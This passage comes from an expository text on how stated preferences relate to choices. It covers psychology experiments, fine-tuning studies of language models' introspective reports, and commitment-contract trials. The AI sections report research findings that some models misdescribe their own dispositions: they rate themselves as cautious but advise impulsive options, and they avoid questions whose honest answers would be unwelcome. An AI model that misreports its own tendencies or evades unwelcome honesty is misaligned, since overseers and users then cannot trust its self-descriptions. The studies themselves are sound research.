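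The simulation also reproduced a more detailed pattern that dissonance theory predicts. After a choice between two attractive items, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and after a choice between two unattractive items, most came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Chance can explain this pattern too. A very high first rating is probably slightly too high, so the ratings of two attractive items both tend to fall the second time, and the rejected item's rating falls further. The ratings of two unattractive items both tend to rise.

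The artefact is largest when ratings are moderately unreliable, as people's ratings of posters and music probably are. If people rated perfectly, two items with equal ratings would have equal true values, and no artificial spread would appear. If their ratings were almost random, the second ratings would be too erratic to show the difference between the items.

### Designs that remove the artefact

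One solution is to add a group of people who rate the items twice before they choose. The experimenter still sorts the items by which one each person eventually picks, so this group also shows the artificial spread, even though choosing cannot have affected their ratings. If people who choose after the first rating and before the second show a larger spread, the difference is evidence that choosing changed their ratings.

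Another solution is to arrange a choice that cannot reflect anyone's taste. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that they could not consciously see. In fact, the computer assigned the destinations only after they had responded. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. Their tastes could not have influenced the choice, so believing they had chosen a place seems to have made it more appealing.

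Izuma and Murayama found some of the early attempts to remove the artefact unconvincing and recommended that researchers give up the traditional design. Later, in a 2021 meta-analysis, Hamutal Enisman and colleagues pooled the results of only those studies designed to avoid the artefact. They concluded that choosing does change preferences, though the average effect was modest. Most of the choices were between options that people liked about equally, so the result does not suggest that choosing could make Nora like a poster she found ugly.

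### After a false outcome

Swap experiments also avoid the artefact, because the experimenter decides which choices to reverse. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, people explained ten of their twenty choices between faces, and in five of those cases the computer showed them the face they had rejected. They rated every face later the same day, and 25 of the 32 participants rated them again about 16 days later. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they originally chose than the one they rejected, in standardised units.

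| After the choice | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the face they had chosen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the face they had rejected | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, explaining a choice moved people's ratings towards whichever face they had explained. But even after a swap, they still rated the face they had originally chosen higher on average. Two weeks later, the three figures were almost identical. With only 25 people, though, the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

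Even the effect on the first day may not have occurred because people believed they had chosen the other face. The swap also gave them extra time to look at it, and people often like things more after seeing them more. A comparison group that saw the rejected face again, without the pretence that they had chosen it, would help separate these explanations.

Changes in opinion may last longer than changes in how attractive people find a stranger. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, working with the group that devised the swap experiments, reported that false feedback about people's political attitudes still influenced those attitudes a week later, especially if people had argued for the position falsely attributed to them. An argument for a political position is presumably easier to remember and repeat than a reason for finding a face attractive.

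### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued more generally that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one. Their best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which they reported in 1971. One of their pairs of bets was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
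| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot when asked to price each bet separately. Suppose Nora chooses the safe bet, then says it is worth $4 to her and the long shot $6. If those are her true values, she should have chosen the long shot, because she would rather have $6 than $4.

A trader could take advantage of this. If Nora owns the long shot, he offers her the safe bet in exchange, and she accepts. He then buys the safe bet from her for $4 and sells her the long shot for $6, so she ends up with the bet she started with and $2 less. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that reversals came from poorly designed experiments, but found that they still occurred when people played for real money.

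A common explanation is that people give different weights to the same features depending on the question. A price is an amount of money, so when people set one, they start from the amount they could win and do not reduce it enough for the risk of losing. When they choose, they give more weight to the near certainty of winning.

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a similar shift in 1988, with two road-safety programmes. One would cost $55 million and leave 500 deaths a year, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. About two thirds of people chose the more expensive programme, which implies that they would pay an extra $43 million to prevent 70 deaths, or about $600,000 for each one. Other people saw the same programmes with one of the costs missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Hardly any of their figures implied that the more expensive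 programme was worth its actual price. Saving lives apparently counted for more when people chose between the programmes than when they filled in a cost.

A small shift in weights can similarly reverse a preference between two flats. Suppose that when Nora chooses between them, she gives size a weight of 5 and quiet a weight of 3.5. Flat A's lead of 0.4 in size is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2, and flat B's lead of 0.5 in quiet is worth 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, so she takes A. If the weight she gives quiet rises to 4.5 when she rates the flats one at a time, B's lead is worth 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, and she rates B higher. An observer comparing her ratings with her choices might decide that she did not know what she preferred, even though each answer correctly reflected the weights she was using at the time.

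People may not notice such shifts. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive Illusions*, followed graduating students through a year of job hunting to test whether people see their preferences as consistent even when they vary. If they do, Nora's feeling that she has always wanted somewhere quiet is weak evidence that she has.

### Whether there was a preference to begin with

When two ways of asking produce different answers, the person may have had no preference until someone asked. The preference may also have been vague. Nora, for example, may have valued the long shot at somewhere between $3 and $6, and the question determined which end she reported. Or she may have had a definite preference that the question changed. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets do not show which explanation is right, because the two bets are worth almost the same on average, so someone with a vague preference between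 them could easily answer both ways.

To find out whether choosing or giving reasons changes a preference, an experimenter would need to measure the preference before asking the question that might change it, and again some weeks later. A random half of the participants could give reasons in between. Gradually improving one option would also help show how much better it must be before everyone prefers it, however the question is asked.

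| What was there before | Answers before giving reasons | When one option is made better | Some weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Vary with the wording and on repetition | No particular advantage reliably settles the answer | No earlier ranking to return to |
| A vague preference | Vary only when the options are close | Answers agree once the advantage exceeds the range of vagueness | Still vary when the options are close |
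| A definite preference that giving reasons changed | Agree across different questions | Giving reasons can overturn even a clear advantage | The new ranking persists, or the old one returns |

People whose preferences are measured repeatedly may remember their first answer and stick to it. To reduce this effect, the experimenter could leave a long gap between measurements or hide the important pairs among many others. The group that gave no reasons would show how much people's answers change anyway.

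The poster study looks most like a case of a definite preference that changed for a while and then returned. Nearly all the women who gave no reasons took a painting, which would be surprising if they had no preference or only a vague one, and those who gave reasons were less satisfied later. But many of the women had probably never compared those five posters before. They arrived with a tendency to like some pictures more than others. If that tendency counts as a preference, giving reasons seems to have interfered with one they already had. If a preference has to be a ranking of those particular posters, both groups formed theirs in the laboratory, and the group that gave reasons formed one that suited them less well.

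## Tests of language models' reports about their preferences

Nobody measured whether the women who chose posters had a preference before they gave reasons. An experimenter cannot give Nora a liking for small, dark flats and then see whether she reports it, but he can do something close to that with a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a vast number of examples. Further training on a smaller set of examples, called fine-tuning, can change which options the model picks. If the experimenter sets how much weight the model gives each attribute, he knows what an accurate report would contain, and if he draws the weights at random, nobody can guess them from what people usually like.

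### Macbeth's taste in flats

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in this way in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 choosers, each of whom chose between options of one kind, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed on five attributes, and each chooser had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.

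Suppose Macbeth's weight is −60 for floor area and 100 for natural light, and every flat has a score from 0 to 1 on each. If flat A leads flat B by 0.5 in area and 0.2 in light, and the two are otherwise equal, A's advantage is

−60 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.2 = −10,

so Macbeth takes B, although it is smaller and darker. The models trained on 50 such choices for each chooser, and the examples never mentioned the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each chooser, and the researchers recovered the weights from these much as one could recover Nora's. The recovered weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely picked up the preferences.

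The researchers asked each model to imagine choosing for Macbeth, but to report only the weight it was giving to each attribute. They did this ten times per chooser and averaged the answers. Each question had its own context window, the text a model has access to as it answers. The model therefore could not infer the weights from its earlier choices, as a person might infer that they care about space after remembering that they turned down several small flats.

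| Correlation of reported weights with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice with correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights nobody planted, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights nobody planted, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

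The first row checks whether the fine-tuned models could have earned credit by guessing. Fine-tuning was imperfect, so a model might have kept some of its usual assumption that people like large flats and earned credit by reporting it. But the original models had the same assumptions, and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights the fine-tuned models were using.

To give the models practice at reporting, the researchers fine-tuned them again on correct reports for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They used the planted weights as the correct answers, though the models had ended up with slightly different ones. The differences probably came from common sense, and the researchers did not want the models to improve just by learning to report them.

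The last two rows concern 100 new choosers whose preferences the researchers had not planted. A model's choice between two cereals for Jean Valjean, for example, depends on its existing assumptions about him. Practice helped here too, so the models had learned something more general than how to repeat planted weights. But the weights for these choosers were not random, so an outsider with similar assumptions might have reported them just as well, which the researchers did not test. They also tested only choices between options with five attributes, so it is unclear whether practice would help a model report on anything else.

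Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' accuracy with the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose. The people had to report nine weights and had seen no examples of correct reports. Each person also got a separate score, whereas the models' figures pool the attributes of all the choosers.

### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

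The fine-tuning gave the models a preference, and it may separately have given them a description of that preference, which they could repeat without consulting the preference. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing.

Similarly, suppose Nora grew up in a silent house, which gave her a liking for quiet, and her parents also kept telling her that she liked quiet. If she now repeats what they told her, she is right, but her liking for quiet plays no part in her saying so. If she moved to a busy street and came to enjoy the noise, she might still say that she liked quiet. A report is grounded if the speaker makes it because she is in the state it describes, so Nora's report before the move is accurate but not grounded.

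Jan Betley and colleagues had faced the same difficulty when they fine-tuned models to take risks and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. They could not tell whether the tendency caused the description or the training caused both. This matters in practice because a report that depends on the preference is more likely than a stored description to stay accurate in situations that the training did not cover.

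Morris and Plunkett at first thought that one experiment avoided the problem. Jack Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as capital letters, to the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A pattern for capital letters has nothing to do with injection, so it seemed unlikely to produce a "yes" unless the model had detected the change. A reader objected that the pattern might make the model more likely to mention capital letters, and that "yes" is a natural way to introduce them. Lindsey then changed the question so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected nothing, and got similar results. This follow-up makes the objection less plausible, but Morris and Plunkett added a note that the experiment might not avoid the problem.

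Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, hold that a causal link is not enough for introspection, because a model must also have access to itself that outsiders lack. Felix Binder and colleagues tested roughly this by training models to predict their own answers, and each model predicted its own answers better than other models could predict them. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model can predict its answer by working it out and then describing it, which would not tell the model why it gave that answer.

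### When a model's reports become accurate

Researchers can look for grounding more directly in a model than in a person, because they can switch off parts of a model and see what changes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, using openly available Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They kept these fixed and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. As before, the models learned to choose for 100 characters with random weights and got no practice in reporting.

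Models of every size learned to choose according to the planted weights, with correlations of about 0.9 between the two. Their reports were much less accurate. Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest model had reported their weights better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. After fine-tuning replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover its earlier accuracy. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up worse than chance, as they tended to report less weight for the attributes that counted more in their choices.

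The researchers then adjusted the training of the largest model and compared two checkpoints, or copies saved at different points in training. At the earlier checkpoint, the model's choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By the later one, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. It is as if Nora had reliably picked quiet flats before she could say that quiet mattered to her. The researchers had tried 15 training settings and kept the one with the best average of good choices and accurate reports partway through training, so the result shows that accurate reports can emerge without practice, but not how often they do.

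The checkpoints seem to differ in where the model stored the preferences. The model processes text in a series of 64 layers. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers, the later checkpoint's choices and reports responded five or six layers sooner than the earlier checkpoint's. They suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if the information is available early enough for other parts of the network to use it.

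A further experiment supports this explanation. The 14-billion-parameter model's reports were poor when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only the later layers gave correlations around zero or below, so the improvement did not come just from training fewer parameters. The researchers speculate that the smaller models' reports were worse than chance because those models stored their preferences too late in the network, but this does not explain why the reports were reversed rather than random.

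The long delay between good choices and accurate reports may be peculiar to Qwen3. Reports from Google's Gemma-4 models either improved along with the choices or never became accurate, and only the larger of the two sizes tested produced accurate ones. Even Qwen3's reports were fairly accurate throughout training in a single run that let the model reason in writing before it answered. But a model that reasons in writing might imagine a few choices and infer its weights from them, much as Carruthers thinks people interpret themselves.

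### Whether choosing and reporting use the same parts

If the model draws on the same stored preference when it chooses and when it reports, the same components should matter for both. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but one was trained on the earlier checkpoint and the other on the later one. All of them chose well, but only those on the later checkpoint reported accurately, with correlations above 0.9, compared with below 0.3 for those on the earlier checkpoint.

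The researchers estimated how much each component of an adapter contributed to the model's choices by gradually turning the adapter up from off to fully on. They did the same for its reports, and compared the two sets of contributions using

similarity = (sum of cᵢ × rᵢ) ÷ √(sum of cᵢ² × sum of rᵢ²),

where cᵢ is component i's contribution to choices and rᵢ its contribution to reports. Suppose an adapter has three components, which contribute 3, 4 and 0 to choices. If they contribute to reports in the same proportions, the similarity is 1. If only the third contributes to reports, it is 0. If they contribute 3, 0 and 4 to reports, only the first matters for both, and the similarity is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36.

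The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 for both their reports and their choices. The inaccurate ones relied most on layer 38 for their reports but on layer 49 for their choices, so their reports seem to have drawn on a layer where the preference was not stored.

These contributions are only estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's components by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and tested the adapter on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to reproduce a given share of the full adapter's effect. This is good evidence that choices and reports shared more of their causes in the accurate group. So much overlap would be less likely if fine-tuning had produced a preference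 and a separate description of it.

However, the two groups were also built on different checkpoints, and the later one had been through more training, which might have increased the overlap for some reason unrelated to the accuracy of reports. Comparing characters within the earlier checkpoint avoids this problem, and is possible because that model reported some characters' weights much more accurately than others'. Across its 100 characters, similarity and accuracy were only weakly related (r = 0.197, uncertainty interval 0.006 to 0.375).

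The scores of the two groups also overlapped, so the test can't reliably classify an individual model. Some models that reported accurately had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right weights for reasons unconnected with how it chooses. A person could do the same. A renter might say that size mattered most to her because she knows it matters to most people. She may well be right, but a correlation between her report and her choices wouldn't show how she arrived at her answer.

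### Stated and revealed preferences without planting

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether models' choices match their stated preferences when nobody has planted a preference. They asked models about general principles, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, and then put the models in particular situations. To test that principle, they had the model pick "she" or "he" for a nurse who walks into a room, and again for an engineer. Averaged over all the topics, the share of answers favouring a principle changed by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash between the general questions and the particular situations.

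Some of these differences are not contradictions. In one case, the model was asked whether people generally put looks above money when choosing a partner, and then had to choose a partner while playing a man called Peter. Someone can think that most people care more about looks and still choose the richer partner for Peter.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers a model may give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflicted. The researchers ranked each model's values separately from the two sets of answers. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer the abstract questions with "equal" or "depends", and the researchers excluded those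 answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they seldom picked a side.

In the abstract comparisons, between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. Many of the preferences that models state in forced choices may therefore be like a person's ranking of the pyramids against the panda, which did not exist until somebody insisted on an answer. The rise to 0.7 is harder to interpret, because leaving out the undecided comparisons selects the ones where agreement is most likely. Mahajan and colleagues also showed models their own stated rankings before giving them the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and the Claude models' choices matched less than before.

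Models can also misdescribe the advice they give. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reworded statements from personality questionnaires as claims about giving advice. For instance, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a claim about recommending that people do so. They asked 25 models how much they agreed with such claims, then had the models advise users in matching situations. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

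The comparison used only situations on which people disagreed, so that a model would not seem inconsistent just for following an obvious norm. But the models had to recommend one action, and a cautious adviser might reasonably suggest acting at once in half of such cases. The questionnaire scores also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others, which is stronger evidence of inconsistency.

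A consistent stated preference may also have little influence on anything else a model does. In Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models repeatedly chose between pairs of outcomes. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing, but offering the preferred outcomes as incentives did not reliably improve the models' performance. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences inferred from models' answers to test questions did not fully predict the models' moves in the last round of games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The mismatch was most consistent for how much the models valued their own payoff.

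### Making models do the task they choose

Many of these "revealed" preferences are still answers about imaginary situations. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticise Gu and colleagues for this, and instead make 20 models choose between tasks and then start on their choice. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the answers to both kinds of task were similar in length. More capable models showed a larger difference.

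The models also chose between questions to answer. The researchers first let them write whatever they liked, then composed questions that called for that kind of writing. Nearly every model preferred these to real questions from Quora. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would pick a different question about six times in seven.

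Several models strongly favoured whichever option came first or whichever came second, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the stockings on the right. Wang and colleagues adjusted their preference scores for this bias, but not their measure of consistency, which counted how often a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models had fewer of these cycles. When the researchers left out the models with a strong order bias, this trend weakened for the Quora questions and was no longer statistically detectable for a set of work tasks.

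Each time, the models said which option they preferred before starting on it, but the researchers did not ask them to describe their general tendencies. The study therefore does not show whether the models could have reported those tendencies accurately. Future studies could compare models' reports with its results, though without planted weights they would again have to rule out guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that nobody trained the models to avoid tedious work, but they could not test where the tendency came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before the final stages of training.

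### From models to people

In the planting experiments, the preferences belonged to characters. A reader who had studied 50 of Macbeth's choices between flats could describe his taste without sharing it, and a model's report may reflect the same kind of knowledge. Plunkett's team later got similar results by telling the model to make its own choices, so the method does not depend on characters. But a model that picks small flats "for itself" will never live in one, and these results do not show that it wants a small flat as Nora might. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a stable tendency to choose, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

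A few rounds of fine-tuning on five numerical weights also have little in common with how people come to want things. Nora's preferences may not fit a simple weighted sum, and she may never have seen quiet listed as an attribute. Yamin and colleagues' *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) cautions that preferences inferred from a model's choices describe its behaviour and not the mechanism that produces it.

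The experiments show that a system can choose consistently according to certain weights yet report those weights wrongly, and that further training can make its reports accurate without any practice in reporting. They leave open whether people learn what they want in the same way. Even Qwen3 and Gemma-4, both language models trained on the same task, came to report accurately in different ways.

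## Field trials in which people restrict their own future choices

So far, the only evidence that the smoker wants to be rid of her craving is that she says so. Her choices might show it too, if someone offered her a way to make it harder for herself to smoke later. Suppose she signs a commitment contract with a friend. She gives him $50, which he will return in six months if she has stopped smoking and give to charity if she hasn't. She can get back at most what she put in, so she would have no reason to sign if she trusted herself to stop without the contract. Economists therefore treat willingness to sign as evidence that people expect to act later on a preference they would rather not act on.

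Signing the contract expresses a second-order preference in a limited sense. The contract makes giving in to the craving more expensive but doesn't change the craving. The smoker may not be thinking about her preferences. She may rank abstaining tomorrow above smoking tomorrow, expect the ranking to reverse by then, and use the money to hold herself to her current ranking. But both rankings are hers, and she is backing one over the other with money as well as words.

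### A deposit against smoking

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested such a contract with a bank on the island of Mindanao in the Philippines. The bank's staff recruited 2,000 smokers in the street. They offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Opening it took a deposit of 50 pesos, about a dollar, and most of the smokers who opened one were then to have a collector visit every week for further deposits. After six months the bank tested their urine for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's deposits to charity. Another 603 smokers could pick a wallet-sized picture, such as a blackened lung, to remind them of the risks. The remaining 616 received only the leaflets that everybody got.

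Of the 781 smokers, 83 (11%) signed. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income, or six months of spending on cigarettes. Even so, 66% of those who signed failed the test or did not take it.

Six months later the bank tested people in all three groups again, with a day or two's notice. This test is more informative because the deposits had already been returned or forfeited and nobody could prepare by abstaining for a few days. In the largest round of recruitment, 18.7% of those tested in the group offered the contract passed, compared with 13.7% in the group given only leaflets. If everyone who missed the test was still smoking, the figures were 11.5% and 8.5%. Across all the rounds, the offer raised the chance of passing by an estimated 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points. These comparisons include everyone who received the offer, so they do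 not depend on whether the people who signed were already more eager to quit.

The contract apparently helped some people stop, and there is also some evidence that signing it reveals a wish to stop. Before they heard about the contract, 29% of those who later signed had said they wanted to stop now, compared with 16% of those who declined. The signers were also more likely to expect to quit within six months and less likely to smell of cigarettes. After signing, 80% of them made further deposits, which they are unlikely to have done by mistake.

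Refusing the contract is much weaker evidence of what a smoker wants than signing it. A smoker who longs to quit may refuse because she is sure she would fail and lose her money. Of the people who said they wanted to stop now, fewer than one in five signed. In the largest round, people who declined the contract were about as likely to have quit a year later as people who had never heard of it, so they do not seem to have been unusually attached to smoking.

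Smokers were also more likely to sign when the contract included weekly visits from a collector. In the rounds where the bank tried both versions, about 22% accepted the contract with visits, compared with 4% without them. Some may have wanted a visitor to answer to, and others may have found the visits convenient. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect on smoking came from the money and how much from contact with the collectors.

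### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

People who sign a commitment contract to push themselves in one direction should turn down a contract that pushes them the other way. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if she went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. She also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if she went 11 times or fewer. Most members answered the same questions about 8 and 16 visits. The researchers would apply one randomly chosen answer from the session, so any answer might count.

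| Threshold | Chose the contract for at least this many visits | Chose the contract for fewer | Share of the first group who also chose the contract for fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Someone might have a good reason to take either contract alone. A member who finds exercise dull but wants to be fit could agree to go to the gym at least 12 times. One who goes to the gym to avoid writing her thesis could agree to go 11 times or fewer. A member who is certain to go 15 times loses nothing by agreeing to at least 12, so she might accept that contract out of indifference. But she can't also be certain of going 11 times or fewer. If she accepts both contracts, at least one puts her $80 at risk, and the two give her opposite incentives.

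About 21% of members accepted both contracts at the 12-visit threshold, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the two choices were unrelated. Members who took one contract were therefore more likely to take the other. If they had been acting on a settled wish to exercise either more or less, they should have been less likely to take the other.

Carrera and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some people may like saying yes, or assume that a researcher would not offer them something useless. Others may misjudge what a contract is worth, and such errors inflate demand even if they are as common in one direction as in the other. Suppose that only 5% of people want a contract and that 10% of all choices are mistakes. The share who accept is then

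0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14,

or 14%, and most of those who accept do not want it. On these assumptions, a trial in which 11% of people signed could contain very few who meant to.

The members do not seem to have been careless or to have confused the two contracts. Those who expected frequent visits thought they were more likely to meet the first contract's terms and less likely to meet the second's. Excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks, or who turned down free money, lowered demand for the contracts to exercise less only from 31% to 30%.

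The contracts also changed the behaviour of people who had not wanted them. In the last round of the study, the researchers gave some members the 12-visit contract whether or not they had preferred it to a guaranteed $80. It increased visits by about 3.5 among members who had wanted it and about 4 among those who had turned it down. A contract's success therefore does not prove that the person who signed it had a second-order preference for it to enforce.

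### How far the doubt extends

No rebuttal of the gym study seems to have been published, but its results leave room for a defence of commitment contracts. More than half of the members who took a contract to exercise more turned down the matching contract to exercise less, and some of them may have understood what they were choosing. The $80 at stake also came from the researchers. In earlier studies of contracts with penalties listed by Carrera and colleagues, an average of 47% of people accepted when the researchers supplied the money and 22% when people had to risk their own. People may think harder about their own money, so the signatures of the smokers, who risked theirs, are probably better evidence than the gym members' choices. Nobody offered the smokers a contract to smoke more, so the share who signed by mistake is unknown.

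*How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (Suchy and Toussaert, 2024) is a plan, written before any results, to examine the problem using meals on a food-ordering platform. People would give their preferences twice, each time by ranking the meals, pricing them and choosing between pairs. Someone who really wants to keep burgers off tomorrow's menu should give similar answers both times and with all three methods.

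Failure to keep a contract also raises doubts about whether people know what restraint they need. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* reports a trial in which people on low incomes designed their own savings plans and chose their own penalties for missing a payment, but 55% defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many had set the penalty too low to change their behavior. They may have known what they wanted to do but misjudged how hard it would be to make themselves do it. Gym members made a similar mistake when they expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks without a reward but went 7.2 times.

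### A measure with degrees

A contract gives only a yes or a no, but Carrera and colleagues also estimated how much people would pay to change their own behaviour. Suppose that Nora expects to go to the gym 8 times if she earns $2 a visit and 9 times if she earns $3. If she cares only about the money and the effort, the increase is worth about $8.50 to her, halfway between $8 and $9, because the ninth visit takes effort that uses up part of its reward. If she would give up $11 to get the increase, the other $2.50 is what she will pay to make herself go more often. In general,

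premium = (extra she would pay ÷ increase in reward per visit) − (average of the visits she expects before and after).

The average premium was $1.20 for each extra dollar of reward, or about $1.78 for each extra visit. This excludes the first dollar, for which people may have paid more because they liked the idea of a reward. Errors matter less here than with a contract, since offers that are too high can offset offers that are too low. But they still make individual figures unreliable, and 34% of the separate estimates were negative.

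Some members first saw a graph of their own past visits and learned that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would come. This information raised their average premium by $1.36 but made them 8 percentage points less likely to take a contract to exercise more. Both reactions make sense, because a member who realises she is likely to skip the gym has more use for encouragement but also more reason to fear losing $80. If seeing themselves accurately can make people less willing to sign a contract, the number who sign is a poor measure of how many want to restrain themselves.

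The premium still depends partly on introspection. People choose how much to pay with real money at stake, but they only report how many visits they expect to make. If Nora privately expected 11 visits but told the researchers 8, she would seem to be paying for self-control when she was paying only for the money she expected to receive.

### Limits on a phone

Offering people a restriction they can try for free avoids some of these difficulties. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a trial of social media use with 1,933 people. According to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), some participants received a phone feature that let them set daily limits for each app, and they usually could not override those limits immediately. Others could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

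Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but having the option reduced social media use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. People who had been paid to cut down also continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their use was partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people have problems with self-control and only partly recognise them.

A mistaken phone limit is easier to notice than a mistaken gym contract, because the phone may shut an app in the middle of a conversation. Noise is therefore less likely to explain why people chose phone limits than why they chose gym contracts. However, the researchers did not offer the opposite restriction, such as a minimum of an hour of Instagram a day. Participants may also have set limits because they thought the researchers expected them to.

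### Three readings of wanting to quit

Steiner gives three readings of wanting to quit: taking a pill, talking and feeling in certain ways, and stopping an AI from treating smoking as a real preference. The trials suggest that these can differ widely. Among the smokers whom the bank offered a contract, 73% said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, but only 11% signed. No pill simply ends the habit. The nearest equivalents are nicotine patches and gum, and Giné and colleagues cite a 2001 survey in which 17% of American smokers had used such a product in the past year. Of the people in their own trial whom the bank offered a warning picture, more than 99% took one, but a year later only 6% said they were actively using it to avoid smoking.

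These figures come from different people and different offers, so we can't tell from them how many individuals would give conflicting answers. But someone easily could. A smoker might refuse the pill because she fears side effects, or because she wants to quit by her own effort, and still sign a contract. Another might gladly take the pill but, until it works, want an AI to help with her craving rather than ignore it. A third might tell her AI never to order cigarettes, even if she later asks for them, and then walk to the shop and buy them herself.

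Nobody seems to have tested the third reading directly. The phone limits come fairly close, because a person who sets one arranges for a device to block her later requests. But the phone only applies a rule about minutes, without inferring what she really wants, so she has not had to say whether her urge to scroll should count as her preference.

To account for these differences, a study would offer the same people all three options, along with a contract, and check whether their answers agreed. If they mostly did, it would be reasonable to speak of a single wish to quit, expressed in several ways. If not, a researcher who reported that a smoker had a second-order preference would have to specify which preference they meant.

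### Preferences at the third level

No study appears to have measured a third-order preference, whether by asking about it or by observing a choice. A smoker might, for example, be tired of wanting to quit and prefer to enjoy her cigarettes in peace. A researcher could test for this preference by offering to block her from signing any more commitment contracts and seeing whether she would pay for that.

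Her payment would be hard to interpret. She might be trying to protect herself from a wish to quit that she regards as mere guilt, or she might have lost money on the last contract and not want to lose more. The researcher would also need to make an opposite offer, as at the gym, to find out how many people would accept any offer.

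## The regress argument about preferences over preferences

A smoker who wants to be rid of her wish to quit has a third-order preference, and she might also dislike having that preference. If her wish to quit outranks her craving because it is of a higher order, then any preference about that wish should outrank it in turn. Critics raised this problem soon after Frankfurt put second-order desires at the centre of his theory of persons. Philosophers still disagree about whether the problem refutes the theory or only shows that it is incomplete.

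### Three addicts

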